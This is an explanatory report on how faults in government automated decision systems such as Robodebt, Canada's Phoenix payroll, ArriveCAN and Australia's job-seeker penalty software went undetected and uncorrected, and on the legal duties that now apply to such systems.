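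The agency had been calling its controls effective before it had finished assessing the risks they needed to address. Its internal auditors had contradicted its statements twice. In August 2019 they warned that it could not be sure of detecting system errors. In June 2024 they found that it "has not taken timely action" on the risks of its older automated processes, and recommended that it finish assessing the risks of every automated process in use.

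The department described a "myriad of exchanges" between the two organisations, whose heads met monthly. But the pension's programme managers met only four times in those three years, and their minutes did not record the causes of problems or how to address them. The department had last updated its own register of pension risks in January 2019. The two organisations did not sign a protocol requiring them to share relevant internal audit reports until February 2024. An official who had read the 2019 audit could have asked which control would catch an error in the calculation, but one who had read only "operating effectively" had no reason to ask. Both organisations have since agreed that future statements should disclose their basis and limitations.

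In July 2025, officials gave Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, a similar reassurance about job-seeker penalties when they briefed her on Deloitte's review of the Targeted Compliance Framework. The briefing is among the papers released with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025). Officials wrote that the "relatively low number of errors" did not justify suspending the whole framework. Two paragraphs later, they wrote that existing controls were insufficient to prevent or detect systemic failures. If the department could not detect such failures, it could not know that errors were few. A minister familiar with the system might have noticed this contradiction, but the officials did not point it out.

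### How Canada launched Phoenix

In 2016 Canada's federal government replaced its 40-year-old payroll software with Phoenix, which calculates the pay of about 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how Phoenix went live. The auditors interviewed officials and read the emails of ten senior executives, including the three who ran the project.

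Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, hired IBM in 2011 to adapt a commercial payroll package. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, had allowed 155 million Canadian dollars for the software, but in spring 2012 IBM put the cost at $274 million. The three executives worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget rather than ask for more money.

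The Phoenix executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions. Phoenix could not process back pay, such as that owed to someone who had temporarily done a superior's job, or automatically calculate the raise for such work. They planned to add these functions after all 101 organisations had switched. They also cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two, which left less time to learn from the first.

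The department had listed 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. The auditors checked 111 of them and found 30 missing. About 16 of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. Roughly four in ten of the sampled functions were therefore missing or known to have failed. Nobody tested Phoenix as a whole, and the pay advisers who would use it never completed their final tests.

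A pilot in one department would have shown how Phoenix worked in practice while the old system kept paying people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects. Rescheduling it would have delayed the launch, so they launched Phoenix without one.

### Warnings before the launch

The executives received several warnings in the months before Phoenix went live.

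| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Advisers at the new central pay office can handle about 150 employees' files each, not the expected 200 | The executives hire no more advisers and still expect 400 files each under Phoenix |
| January 2016 | Departments report that data errors could leave hundreds of employees unpaid or wrongly paid | The project's February dashboards rate departments as ready |
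| 27 January 2016 | The consultancy S.i. Systems raises concerns about security, upgrades and contingency plans | Its review nevertheless concludes that Phoenix is ready |
| Late January 2016 | Fourteen departments and agencies raise significant concerns, including about failed tests | Officials say the problems are solved or in hand |
| 11 February 2016 | The consultancy Gartner warns that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time | The executives do not consider the report before the launch |

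The dashboards offered reassurance that nobody could check. When the auditors asked, the department could not explain how the project had calculated some of the readiness scores or produce the data. The S.i. Systems review was less independent than it looked, because the executives had helped write its questions and approved its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

On 29 January, officials briefed more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run Canada's departments. They disclosed that Phoenix had more than 100 outstanding defects but said manual solutions were in place. They also warned that a delay would be risky, because the government lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system going. A deputy minister who knew how far behind the central pay office was could have asked who would do the manual work. But the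 meeting was only for sharing information and had no power to delay the launch.

On 18 February the executives told their Deputy Minister that everything was ready. The briefing documents left out the significant problems, and the executives did not mention Gartner's warnings. The Deputy Minister had no other source of information. The executives or people who reported to them chaired ten of the Phoenix project's eleven committees, and the executives passed on the advice of the other. The department's internal auditors had planned four audits of the project but carried out none.

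The first 34 organisations switched six days later. Nobody had documented a decision to proceed. On one payday in April 2017, about half of employees had errors in their pay, and by the end of June, overpayments and underpayments totalled more than $520 million.

The auditors called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight" and judged the launch unreasonable given the information available at the time. They found that the executives knew about missing functions, failed tests and security risks, but doubted that the executives understood the full extent of the problems. This could happen if the executives had a workaround for each defect but never added up the work the workarounds would require. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018) acknowledges that the audit could list the mistakes but could not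 explain why nobody stopped the project.

The Deputy Minister needed to hear from someone outside the project, and better knowledge of the code would have helped little. The auditors recommended mandatory independent reviews before each major decision, with the results going directly to the deputy minister. An agency could also let a department that will use the system report its test results directly to the agency's leaders, bypassing the project team.

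### What happens when the system stops

Software is easiest to stop when it takes something away. For example, people keep their payments if an agency pauses a program that cancels benefits. But switching off Phoenix, Canada's federal payroll system, would have left employees unpaid unless another system had taken over. Gartner had recommended launching Phoenix gradually and running the old system alongside it, which would have given the government a fallback and a way to check Phoenix's results.

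Officials finished the department's contingency plan for the Phoenix pay system less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix failed to run, and did not anticipate that it might run but pay people incorrectly. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep operating while staff looked for a solution, but the plan did not set out who would do what.

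An agency can often stop just part of a system. The heating allowance agency could keep using the program for people who get a weekly payslip and send everyone else's claims to a caseworker. If 80 of those claims arrive each week and each takes fifteen minutes, caseworkers will need twenty hours a week to handle them. The agency should work this out before the launch, because a leader who doesn't know what will replace the system has a strong reason not to stop it.

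### From the first warning to the pause

The Secretary of Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was the leader who could pause the cancellations. She did so on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after an outside lawyer had questioned whether they were lawful. The department later gave the Ombudsman a chronology of the delay.

The lawyer, from the government's own legal practice (the Australian Government Solicitor), raised the problem on 11 September 2023. The department took 39 days to send a formal request for advice, partly because it was consulting Services Australia about the wording. It asked for an answer by 3 November. The lawyers pushed their estimated delivery date back to mid-November, then December, then the new year. They delivered a first draft on 25 March 2024, 101 days before the pause.

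Many entries in the chronology concern facts about the system. The lawyers repeatedly asked how the software and the officials at the two agencies produced a cancellation, and in June 2024 they were still compiling a summary of the facts. The Secretary wrote that the "convoluted design" of the decision-making made the advice more complex than she had hoped. A completed row of a traceability table would have answered some of the lawyers' questions in September.

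*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* accepts that it is unclear whether the department should have paused cancellations at the first warning. But it argues that the department knew enough to act once it had the March draft, and that waiting passed the risk to job seekers. The Secretary replied that she had no advice based on all the relevant facts until July. The lawyers had told the department in late May to treat the draft as provisional, and they withdrew it in July. The chronology does not give the draft's conclusions, so it is hard to say how clear the warning was.

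However, the Secretary eventually acted on the lawyers' preliminary views, three days after meeting them and before the final advice arrived on 23 September. She could have provisionally paused the cancellations earlier.

Pausing the cancellations would have cost the government little, roughly 12,000 Australian dollars a week in payments, even if every cancellation had turned out to be lawful. This estimate assumes about eight cancellations a week, since the agencies made 985 unlawful ones over about 27 months, and uses the average of about $1,445 that the department later repaid people. If the cancellations were evenly spread, about 360 came after the lawyer's warning and about 120 after the March draft.

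Since April 2022 the Act had said that the Secretary "may" cancel, where it previously said "must". This weakens the objection that a civil servant should not suspend a penalty that parliament created just because a lawyer has doubts. After a pause, the agency can also still decide the postponed cases once the law is clear, whereas a later correction cannot undo the four weeks a person has spent without income. An agency could agree in advance that a named official may pause, for 30 days at a time, any function that stops people's payments, as soon as a lawyer or engineer gives a credible reason. The time limit would force leaders to review the evidence and keep them from forgetting the pause.

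### Checking that the pause works

The department paused four kinds of penalty over eight months.

| In effect from | Penalty paused |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellation after a third failure in the Penalty Zone |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellation for not meeting a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancellation and a period without payment for an "unemployment failure", such as losing a job through misconduct |
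| 6 March 2025 | Loss of one or two weeks' payment in the Penalty Zone |

*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* states that 45 people had their payments automatically cancelled after the Secretary's decision to pause. A footnote and the department's reply show that these people had missed reconnection requirements, which are tasks someone must complete to get a suspended payment back. The cancellations took place between October and December 2024, after the second pause had begun, so they do not show that the July pause failed, even though the statement follows a description of that pause. The department accepted that the cancellations should not have happened, but its reply does not explain how they did.

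The cancellations appeared in the department's published statistics for that quarter. Someone who checked the count every morning could have noticed the first cancellation within a day, before another 44 people lost their payments.

The agency has to count cancellations for long enough to tell whether a pause is working. Before July 2024, cancellations in the Penalty Zone averaged about 1.2 a day. If they occurred independently at that rate, the chance of a day without any was e^−1.2, or 30%, so one such day would have been weak evidence that the pause was working. The chance of a whole week without any was less than 1 in 4,000. Such a week would have been good evidence that the software had stopped cancelling payments in the usual way, but the agency would have had to keep counting in case the software could also cancel them in another way. The agency could also have tested the pause on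 a copy of the system by recording a third failure for an invented job seeker and checking that the payment continued.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department pauses Penalty Zone cancellations manually. Staff can miss a step, so continued checks are more important. It would be safer for programmers to disable the cancellation function, provided they test the change first.

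Letters can also keep going out after the software is stopped. In February 2025, seven months after the pause began, Services Australia was still warning people that their payments might be cancelled if they missed another requirement. The department did not update its guidelines for employment service providers until June. It made no public announcement in July 2024, and it first told the Ombudsman about the problem in late November. The Ombudsman thought it should have done so in July. An earlier announcement would have let people who had lost their payments ask for a review while they still had their records.

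### Correcting past decisions

Once the system has stopped making wrong decisions, the agency has to deal with those it has already made. For the heating allowance, the work would consist of six steps:

1. Date the fault. The first wrong refusal was on 4 March 2024 and the corrected program went live on 28 April 2025, so the agency has to examine 60 weeks of decisions.
2. Find everyone affected. Staff search for every refused applicant with fewer than twelve payslips, whether or not the person complained.
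3. Recalculate each claim by dividing by twelve, using the income limit in force at the time.
4. Repay $30 for every week the person should have received the allowance.
5. Notify each person of the mistake, the amount and how to dispute it.
6. Retest the corrected program on all these cases, and on a sample of claims it previously decided correctly.

Agencies tend to date a fault from the first complaint, which may come years after the first wrong decision. If nobody recorded when a rule changed, staff can work backwards, recalculating a few cases from each month until the errors disappear. The search should also cover other decisions that rely on the same rule or assumption. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations for missed reconnection requirements, and cited a Guardian report on an analysis that estimated more than 300,000 people had had their payments illegally cancelled. He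 did not endorse that figure, but if it is even roughly right, the 964 people in the first group are a small fraction of those affected.

To recalculate a payment, the agency needs data that it may not have. Someone wrongly refused on 4 March 2024 could be owed up to $1,800, but only for weeks in which her income stayed below the limit. The agency stopped collecting her payslips when it refused her. It can ask her to find a year of old payslips, get the figures from the tax authority, or assume that she remained eligible. Since the agency made the mistake, it should first look for the figures itself, and assume she was eligible in any weeks they don't cover.

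A decision that depends on judgement cannot be recalculated. For each of the 964 job seekers, the department asked whether an official who had properly considered the person's circumstances would still have cancelled the payment. It compensated only those whose payments it thought would have continued, because its compensation scheme required evidence of an actual loss. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people and paid 604 of them a total of $872,963.80.

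The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The cancellations had been unlawful regardless of what a proper decision would have been, and people who disagreed with the outcome had to find evidence from up to three years earlier. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid penalties for late bills had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman wanted the department to ask people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding how much to pay. Each case would take longer, but people would go through the process only once.

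Paying the remaining 313 people the same average amount would have cost about $450,000, close to the $439,142 contract price of Deloitte's review. The scheme's rules might not have allowed this, but the government could have created a simpler scheme. Almost half of those affected were First Nations people, compared with 16% of people using the employment services, and about a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or difficulty with reading. People in these circumstances are particularly likely to struggle with a second round of forms.

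Correction works differently when the error was in people's favour. Services Australia waived all the overpayments caused by the superannuation fault, so pensioners did not have to repay money they had probably spent. An agency that repays people it underpaid and waives the debts of people it overpaid bears the cost of its mistake in both cases.

The department's letters to job seekers made the process harder to follow. The first letter did not say when or why the cancellation had taken place. The letter announcing compensation did not state the amount, which Services Australia sent separately. Someone who receives the two letters weeks apart can't easily tell whether the sum is right or whether to claim more.

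The last step is to retest the system. The department had already learned why this matters when its repair of the Penalty Zone software produced 99 wrong penalties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) says that the department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendation not to resume the cancellations until it can show that they comply with the law, and later accepted the recommendations of his second report. The Point (2026) reports that the government has announced $44 million to fix known problems with the framework, largely for human decision-makers. These officials will need better information than their predecessors had. In interviews that the Ombudsman's staff observed, notes from employment service providers were often minimal and generic, and the outcome depended heavily on how well job seekers could explain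 their circumstances.

### Legal duties on agencies and their leaders

The European Union, the United States and Canada have each made some of these tasks formal duties. The EU's AI Act classes AI that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits as high-risk. The duties for such systems now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and later for many systems already in use. Under Article 26, an agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agency that has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. Under that rule, an agency could hardly wait ten months for settled legal advice before acting. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first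 use such a system, and to plan what they will do if those risks materialise.

The Act requires agencies to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Most of the faults described so far took longer than that to discover. An agency that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to correct decisions it later finds to be wrong, so its leaders should choose a longer period where privacy law allows.

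US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The waiver makes a named person responsible for the exception, and Phoenix had no such person. The memorandum does not bind state governments, so it would not cover the systems in Michigan or Arkansas.

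Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires the responsible assistant deputy minister to complete and publish an impact assessment before a system goes live. The assessment assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision and the department must have a contingency plan. The head of the department must approve level-three systems, and the Treasury Board must approve level-four systems. Officials must also consult their lawyers from the design stage. The directive's value depends on how honestly departments complete the assessment. A leader who approves a system based on an uninformative summary is no better informed than the Deputy Minister who heard only that Phoenix was ready.

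Canada's directive covers both learned models and software that follows written rules, but the EU Act and the US memorandum generally exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A program like Australia's pension system or the heating allowance calculator could therefore run for years without triggering any duty under either document to test, monitor or suspend it. An agency's leaders can voluntarily apply the same requirements to such programs, and the cases in Australia give them good reason to.

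A legal duty also needs a deadline. The Act that required Australia's Digital Protections Framework did not set one, and the Secretary postponed the framework. The Ombudsman thought the Secretary could have issued it and revised it later, and that when the law sets no deadline, an agency head should act as soon as reasonably practicable.

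## How much of the delay in detecting harm is due to opacity

When a lawyer questioned the automatic cancellation of payments, Australia's employment department knew that its software did this, but it took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. At the Dutch probation service, nobody noticed the swapped formulas in OxRec for about seven years. A clear account of the software would probably have shortened the Dutch delay much more than the Australian one. Apart from opacity, a fault may last because officials see it but have reasons not to act, or because they lack the staff and money to look for it.

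### Three explanations and their predictions

Opacity may delay detection because knowledge of a system is so divided that no single person can see the fault. If this is the main cause of delay, officials are acting in good faith, and they should take a long time to discover a fault but repair it soon after they recognise it.

Delay may also arise because agencies are unwilling to stop a system. A pause can wipe out a budget saving or embarrass a minister, and admitting one wrong decision may expose the agency to thousands of claims. The people who would face these consequences are often the ones who decide whether to act. If this explanation is right, the agency receives early warnings but does little about them until a court or the public forces it to stop.

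Lack of capacity may be the most common reason harm is detected late. Canada's border agency, for example, maintains more than 180 IT systems. Staff testing one system cannot test another at the same time, so even honest officials with readable code would find many faults late, and the faults they knew about would not all be fixed right away.

| Explanation | Discovery time | Correction time | What investigators should find in the files |
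|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Long | Short | No early warning from anyone who understood the fault |
| Unwillingness | Short | Long | Early warnings, unfinished legal advice, a stop forced from outside |
| Lack of capacity | Long | Long | Backlogs, postponed tests, requests for more staff |

Opacity does not explain the delay if the fault would have lasted just as long had the agency received a complete and readable description of its system on the first day.

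### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Robodebt is the hardest case for the opacity explanation because its method, which relied on dividing by 26, is easy to understand. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (later Services Australia) used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this happened, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the commission's final report.

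Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. If a recipient did not supply better information, the software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $100 that fortnight. A shop assistant earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives the full $500 in each. Then she finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

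```
Averaged income       26,000 / 26            =  1,000 a fortnight
Reduction             (1,000 - 100) x 0.50   =    450
Benefit "due"         500 - 450              =     50
"Overpayment"         450 x 13 fortnights    =  5,850
Penalty               10% of 5,850           =    585
Total demand                                 =  6,435
```

She owes nothing. The department's letter asks her to check her employer's name and the amount, $26,000, which is correct. The software averages that amount if she confirms it, and also if she never replies because the letter went to an old address. To prevent this, she needs payslips that may be five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

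Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and few recipients did. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that more than 90% had periods when their income differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over $200. A version of the article on Austaxpolicy adds that most unemployed people and students received payments for only part of the year.

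Australian welfare agencies had averaged incomes since at least the mid-1990s, but as a last resort. Compliance officers first contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. Robodebt applied averaging by default to a pool of 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, and the government later added more years.

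### Doubts in 2014 and 2015

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, reconstructs the scheme's origins from internal emails. In June 2014 compliance staff at Human Services wrote that legislation was "not a barrier" to averaging, citing a section of the Social Security Act. The next month a department lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving a figure. The manager developing the idea told colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Staff concluded that wrong debts were an existing risk that reviews and appeals would deal with.

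In November 2014 an analyst tried the method on tax data for 2010–11, and it produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. This did not show how many of the overpayments were real, because the cases came from a pool of people whose records already did not match. The department could have checked 50 of the cases by obtaining payslips and working out each fortnight separately.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law and policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea at around the same time. The lawyers said averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and the department's policy staff said the resulting debts might be wrong. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But Social Services repeatedly raised the need for new legislation in January and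 February 2015. Human Services then told both departments' ministers, in a minute dated 12 February, that Social Services thought the law needed to change.

Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the departments had a draft for cabinet stating that no legislation was required. The draft did not mention averaging or any legal risk, and it falsely claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

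The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed so much in two weeks. The draft still provided for 866,857 reviews, and its expected gross savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The officials also had a reason to avoid asking for a new law. It would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and parliament might well have refused to pass it.

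The National Anti-Corruption Commission was more willing to accept that some of those involved had not known how the scheme worked. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by telling two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had relied on similar assurances. Morrison had 51 proposals from his portfolio before the committee. It met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from summaries. The commission found that he had trusted the summary and had not acted corruptly.

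If this account is right, opacity helped the scheme get through cabinet, but an official created some of that opacity by lying. A traceability table would have helped only if an honest person had filled it in. The commission also blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable and pressure from a senior manager. It thought competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the proposal, at least until parliament changed the law.

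### From the first complaints to November 2019

Piloting began in April 2015. Only about 40% of the people in that year's pilots contacted the department, so officials could expect the software to average the incomes of many people who had never replied. They launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and were soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

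Outsiders identified the fault within about three months of the full launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the human services minister that averaging was producing wrong debts because it ignored people's actual fortnightly incomes. The press reported on families who had received demands at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. In January 2017 the department paused the online system to improve it, but kept using averaging.

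The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation that month. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who considered averaging acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent him the 2014 opinion and told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the plan had always let them do so. The Ombudsman reported in April that the business rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman or trying to, but it saw too little admissible evidence to refer her or Withnell to prosecutors.

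Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and on 8 March 2017 one of its members ruled that averaging was unlawful. According to the Royal Commission, Human Services corrected the individual case after such rulings and otherwise ignored them. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level to settle whether averaging was lawful. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them that someone with the same complaint had won.

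In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised. In March 2019 government lawyers reached a similar view while defending a lawsuit brought by a recipient named Masterton. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September that an average could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone.

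The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, which reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Only two of its 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions: a common legal framework that would open business rules to outside experts, and a body to audit such systems. Many of the others concern legal advice, record-keeping and the conduct of officials.

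### When did the department know?

Robodebt's discovery time depends on whose recognition counts. The table takes the pilot's start as the date of the first wrong decision.

| Moment of recognition | Discovery time | Correction time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot, when officials received the legal and practical objections | None | 55 months |
| January 2017, after the public complaints | 21 months | 34 months |
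| September 2019, when the Solicitor-General gave his advice | 53 months | 2 months |

Under the last row, Robodebt would look like a case of opacity, but an agency could also postpone recognition by not asking for advice. Recognition begins when someone at the operator understands the fault, and several officials had read the objections before April 2015. One can still argue that they had heard a doubt but not yet recognised a fault, especially if they believed their own reading of the Act. That defence is much weaker after December 2016, when the department had an outside explanation of the error and a growing number of examples.

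Most of the harm came from 2017 onwards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, about four-fifths of the total. The government that published these figures had an interest in blaming its predecessor, but it took them from an exhibit at the Royal Commission. Not every review led to a debt, but a decision in January 2017 to stop averaging would have spared most of the people the scheme eventually pursued.

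Lack of capacity does not explain those 34 months. When the online system failed, Human Services brought in many temporary staff to answer questions. A few of them could have recalculated a sample of debts from payslips.

### A quarantine error that lasted three weeks

Canada's ArriveCAN app shows how quickly a government can find and repair a fault. During the pandemic, travellers used it to submit their vaccination details before entering the country, and fully vaccinated people did not have to quarantine. In version 3.0, released on 28 June 2022, if someone with an Apple device selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later, the app kept the default answer of "false" instead of calculating whether the travellers were exempt from quarantine.

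The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) reports that about 10,200 travellers received messages after they went home, wrongly telling them to quarantine or risk a fine of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. Border officers could not see the mistake because their own software worked out the quarantine exemption separately and gave the right result. The border agency had run more than 1,800 tests on the new version of ArriveCAN and 2,700 regression tests without finding the fault.

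The agency says it identified the fault on 14 July and fixed it on 20 July, so it took 16 days to discover the fault and six to correct it. A government answer in parliament, published by openparliament.ca (2022), dates the fix to 21 July. Travellers waited until 26 July, 12 days after the agency identified the fault, for an email telling them to ignore the messages, as Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022) also reported.

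The fault was rare, affecting about 0.2% of the travellers who crossed the border during the three weeks it lasted. But each affected traveller knew that they were vaccinated and that an officer had just let them through, so they could recognise the error without understanding the app. The agency also had little to lose by repairing it, since no budget saving depended on sending vaccinated people into quarantine.

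The 16-day figure may be too low. At least two months before version 3.0, the app's contact page already had a form for vaccinated people who were receiving quarantine messages. The agency told the Privacy Commissioner that its helplines had been telling such callers to ignore the messages even before the fault. The agency may only have been preparing for a possible problem. But if earlier versions had also sent wrong messages, helpline staff were settling individual cases without anyone looking for the cause.

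The agency was much slower to correct its records, which still listed the travellers as subject to quarantine. In February 2023 it refused the Privacy Commissioner's recommendation to change them. It announced that it had corrected them on 30 May, the day the Commissioner's special report went to parliament and more than ten months after the repair. By then the agency understood the fault completely, so opacity cannot explain this delay. The agency had also blamed the original mistake on a lack of time, because changing rules had led it to issue 177 further releases in two and a half years. The Commissioner accepted that argument for the start of a crisis but not for an app more than two years old.

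### Comparing the cases

The table lists the faults for which at least some dates are known. A blank means that the date is unknown or in dispute.

| Case | First wrong decision | First internal warning | Recognition | Stop | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2015 | July 2014 | January 2017 at the latest | November 2019 | About 381,000 refunded |
| ArriveCAN | June 2022 | | July 2022 | July 2022 | About 10,200 |
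| British child benefit | August 2025 | | October 2025 | End of October 2025 | About 14,000 |
| Job-seeker cancellations | April 2022 | April 2021, as a query | September 2023 | July 2024 | 964 |
| Overlong stays in the Penalty Zone | July 2018 | April 2020 | April 2020 or July 2023 | September 2023 | 1,165 |
| Premature entries into the Penalty Zone | July 2018 | | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
| Australian age pension | June 2010 | | By December 2019 | December 2022 | 26,409 overpayments |
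| OxRec | 2018 | | July 2025 | Autumn 2025 | |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | | | August 2015 | About 44,000 findings reversed |
| Horizon | | By 2006, at the supplier | | | About 1,000 wrongly charged |
| Dutch childcare benefits | | March 2017 | | | Tens of thousands of parents |
| Phoenix | February 2016 | July 2015 | | | About half of 290,000 employees on one payday |

For eight of these faults, there are enough dates to compare how long discovery and correction took. Discovery took longer in six, and correction took longer in Robodebt. The overlong stays are unclear because the sources disagree about when the department recognised them. The number of faults in each group therefore suggests that delay was more often due to opacity or lack of capacity than to unwillingness.

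Counting people gives the opposite answer. Robodebt alone led to refunds for about 381,000 people. The other seven faults affected roughly 53,000 in total, if we count each pension overpayment as one person and leave out OxRec, for which there is no count. The harms also differ, since an overpaid pensioner who kept the money lost much less than someone who received a false debt.

OxRec's swapped formulas and the missing superannuation both lasted because nobody made simple checks that would probably have exposed them. A long discovery time therefore does not prove that a system was hard to understand, and it sets only an upper limit on the delay that opacity can explain.

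Opacity and lack of capacity also reinforce each other, which makes it impossible to assign each a percentage of the delay. Suppose an agency can find a fault only if it has readable code and someone to read it. An agency with neither can gain one and still find nothing. Poor documentation also reduces capacity, because an official who needs two hours to trace a rule that should take ten minutes can check only a twelfth as many rules.

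### Leaders who did not ask

The table lists the first warning and recognition in separate columns because leaders sometimes stay uninformed when the information is within reach. Social Services did not have Clayton Utz's draft on Robodebt finalised. Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's problems but never took delivery of its critical report. The Royal Commission suspected that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had told the consultants not to provide it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked both sides for records of such an instruction, obtained none from the consultants, and found that Campbell had not acted corruptly.

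Wilson's case is more complicated, since her ignorance began with opacity but lasted partly because she did not ask questions. According to the commission, Human Services had assured her that the scheme would not use averaging, so at first she was deceived. But she did not check afterwards whether the department had kept its word, and she showed little interest in the problems that led to the Ombudsman's investigation. She might have learned that averaging was being used if she had telephoned in 2015 to ask how the pilot calculated a debt.

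Officials' unwillingness to hear about problems can also hide those problems from others. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, the public administration scholar Richard Mulgan (2024) describes senior officials who did not welcome bad news, which discouraged staff from reporting problems they had seen. Many important meetings and warnings went unrecorded. A new manager who searched the files would have found little, and could truthfully have told a minister that she knew of no objections.

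Leaders can create a shortage of capacity in the same way. In January 2017 the government asked its Digital Transformation Agency to review progress on the online system. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that the agency was given four days instead of four weeks, and that it insisted nobody should present its involvement as an endorsement. In four days the agency might have been able to examine the screens that recipients saw, but it could hardly have tested whether the debts were right.

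Investigators can disagree about whether a failure to inquire was dishonest. The Royal Commission raised the possibility that Morrison had dishonestly refrained from an obvious inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this, partly because a minister who suspected a deception would have expected it to come out and damage him. It quoted a judge in the recipients' class action, who thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to explain such events as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Independent Australia's opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* accuses the Anti-Corruption Commission of accepting self-serving accounts and criticises it for hearing witnesses in private. The private hearings do make its judgements of credibility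 hard for outsiders to check.

Rules about paperwork can make it harder for officials to avoid an answer. The Royal Commission recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months of receiving it or record why they had not. It also recommended that agencies tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings. Neither rule requires anyone to prove what a leader privately knew. If the three-month limit had applied to the draft advice of August 2018, someone would have had to finalise it or record why not by November, a year before the scheme ended.

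### Faults that nobody has found

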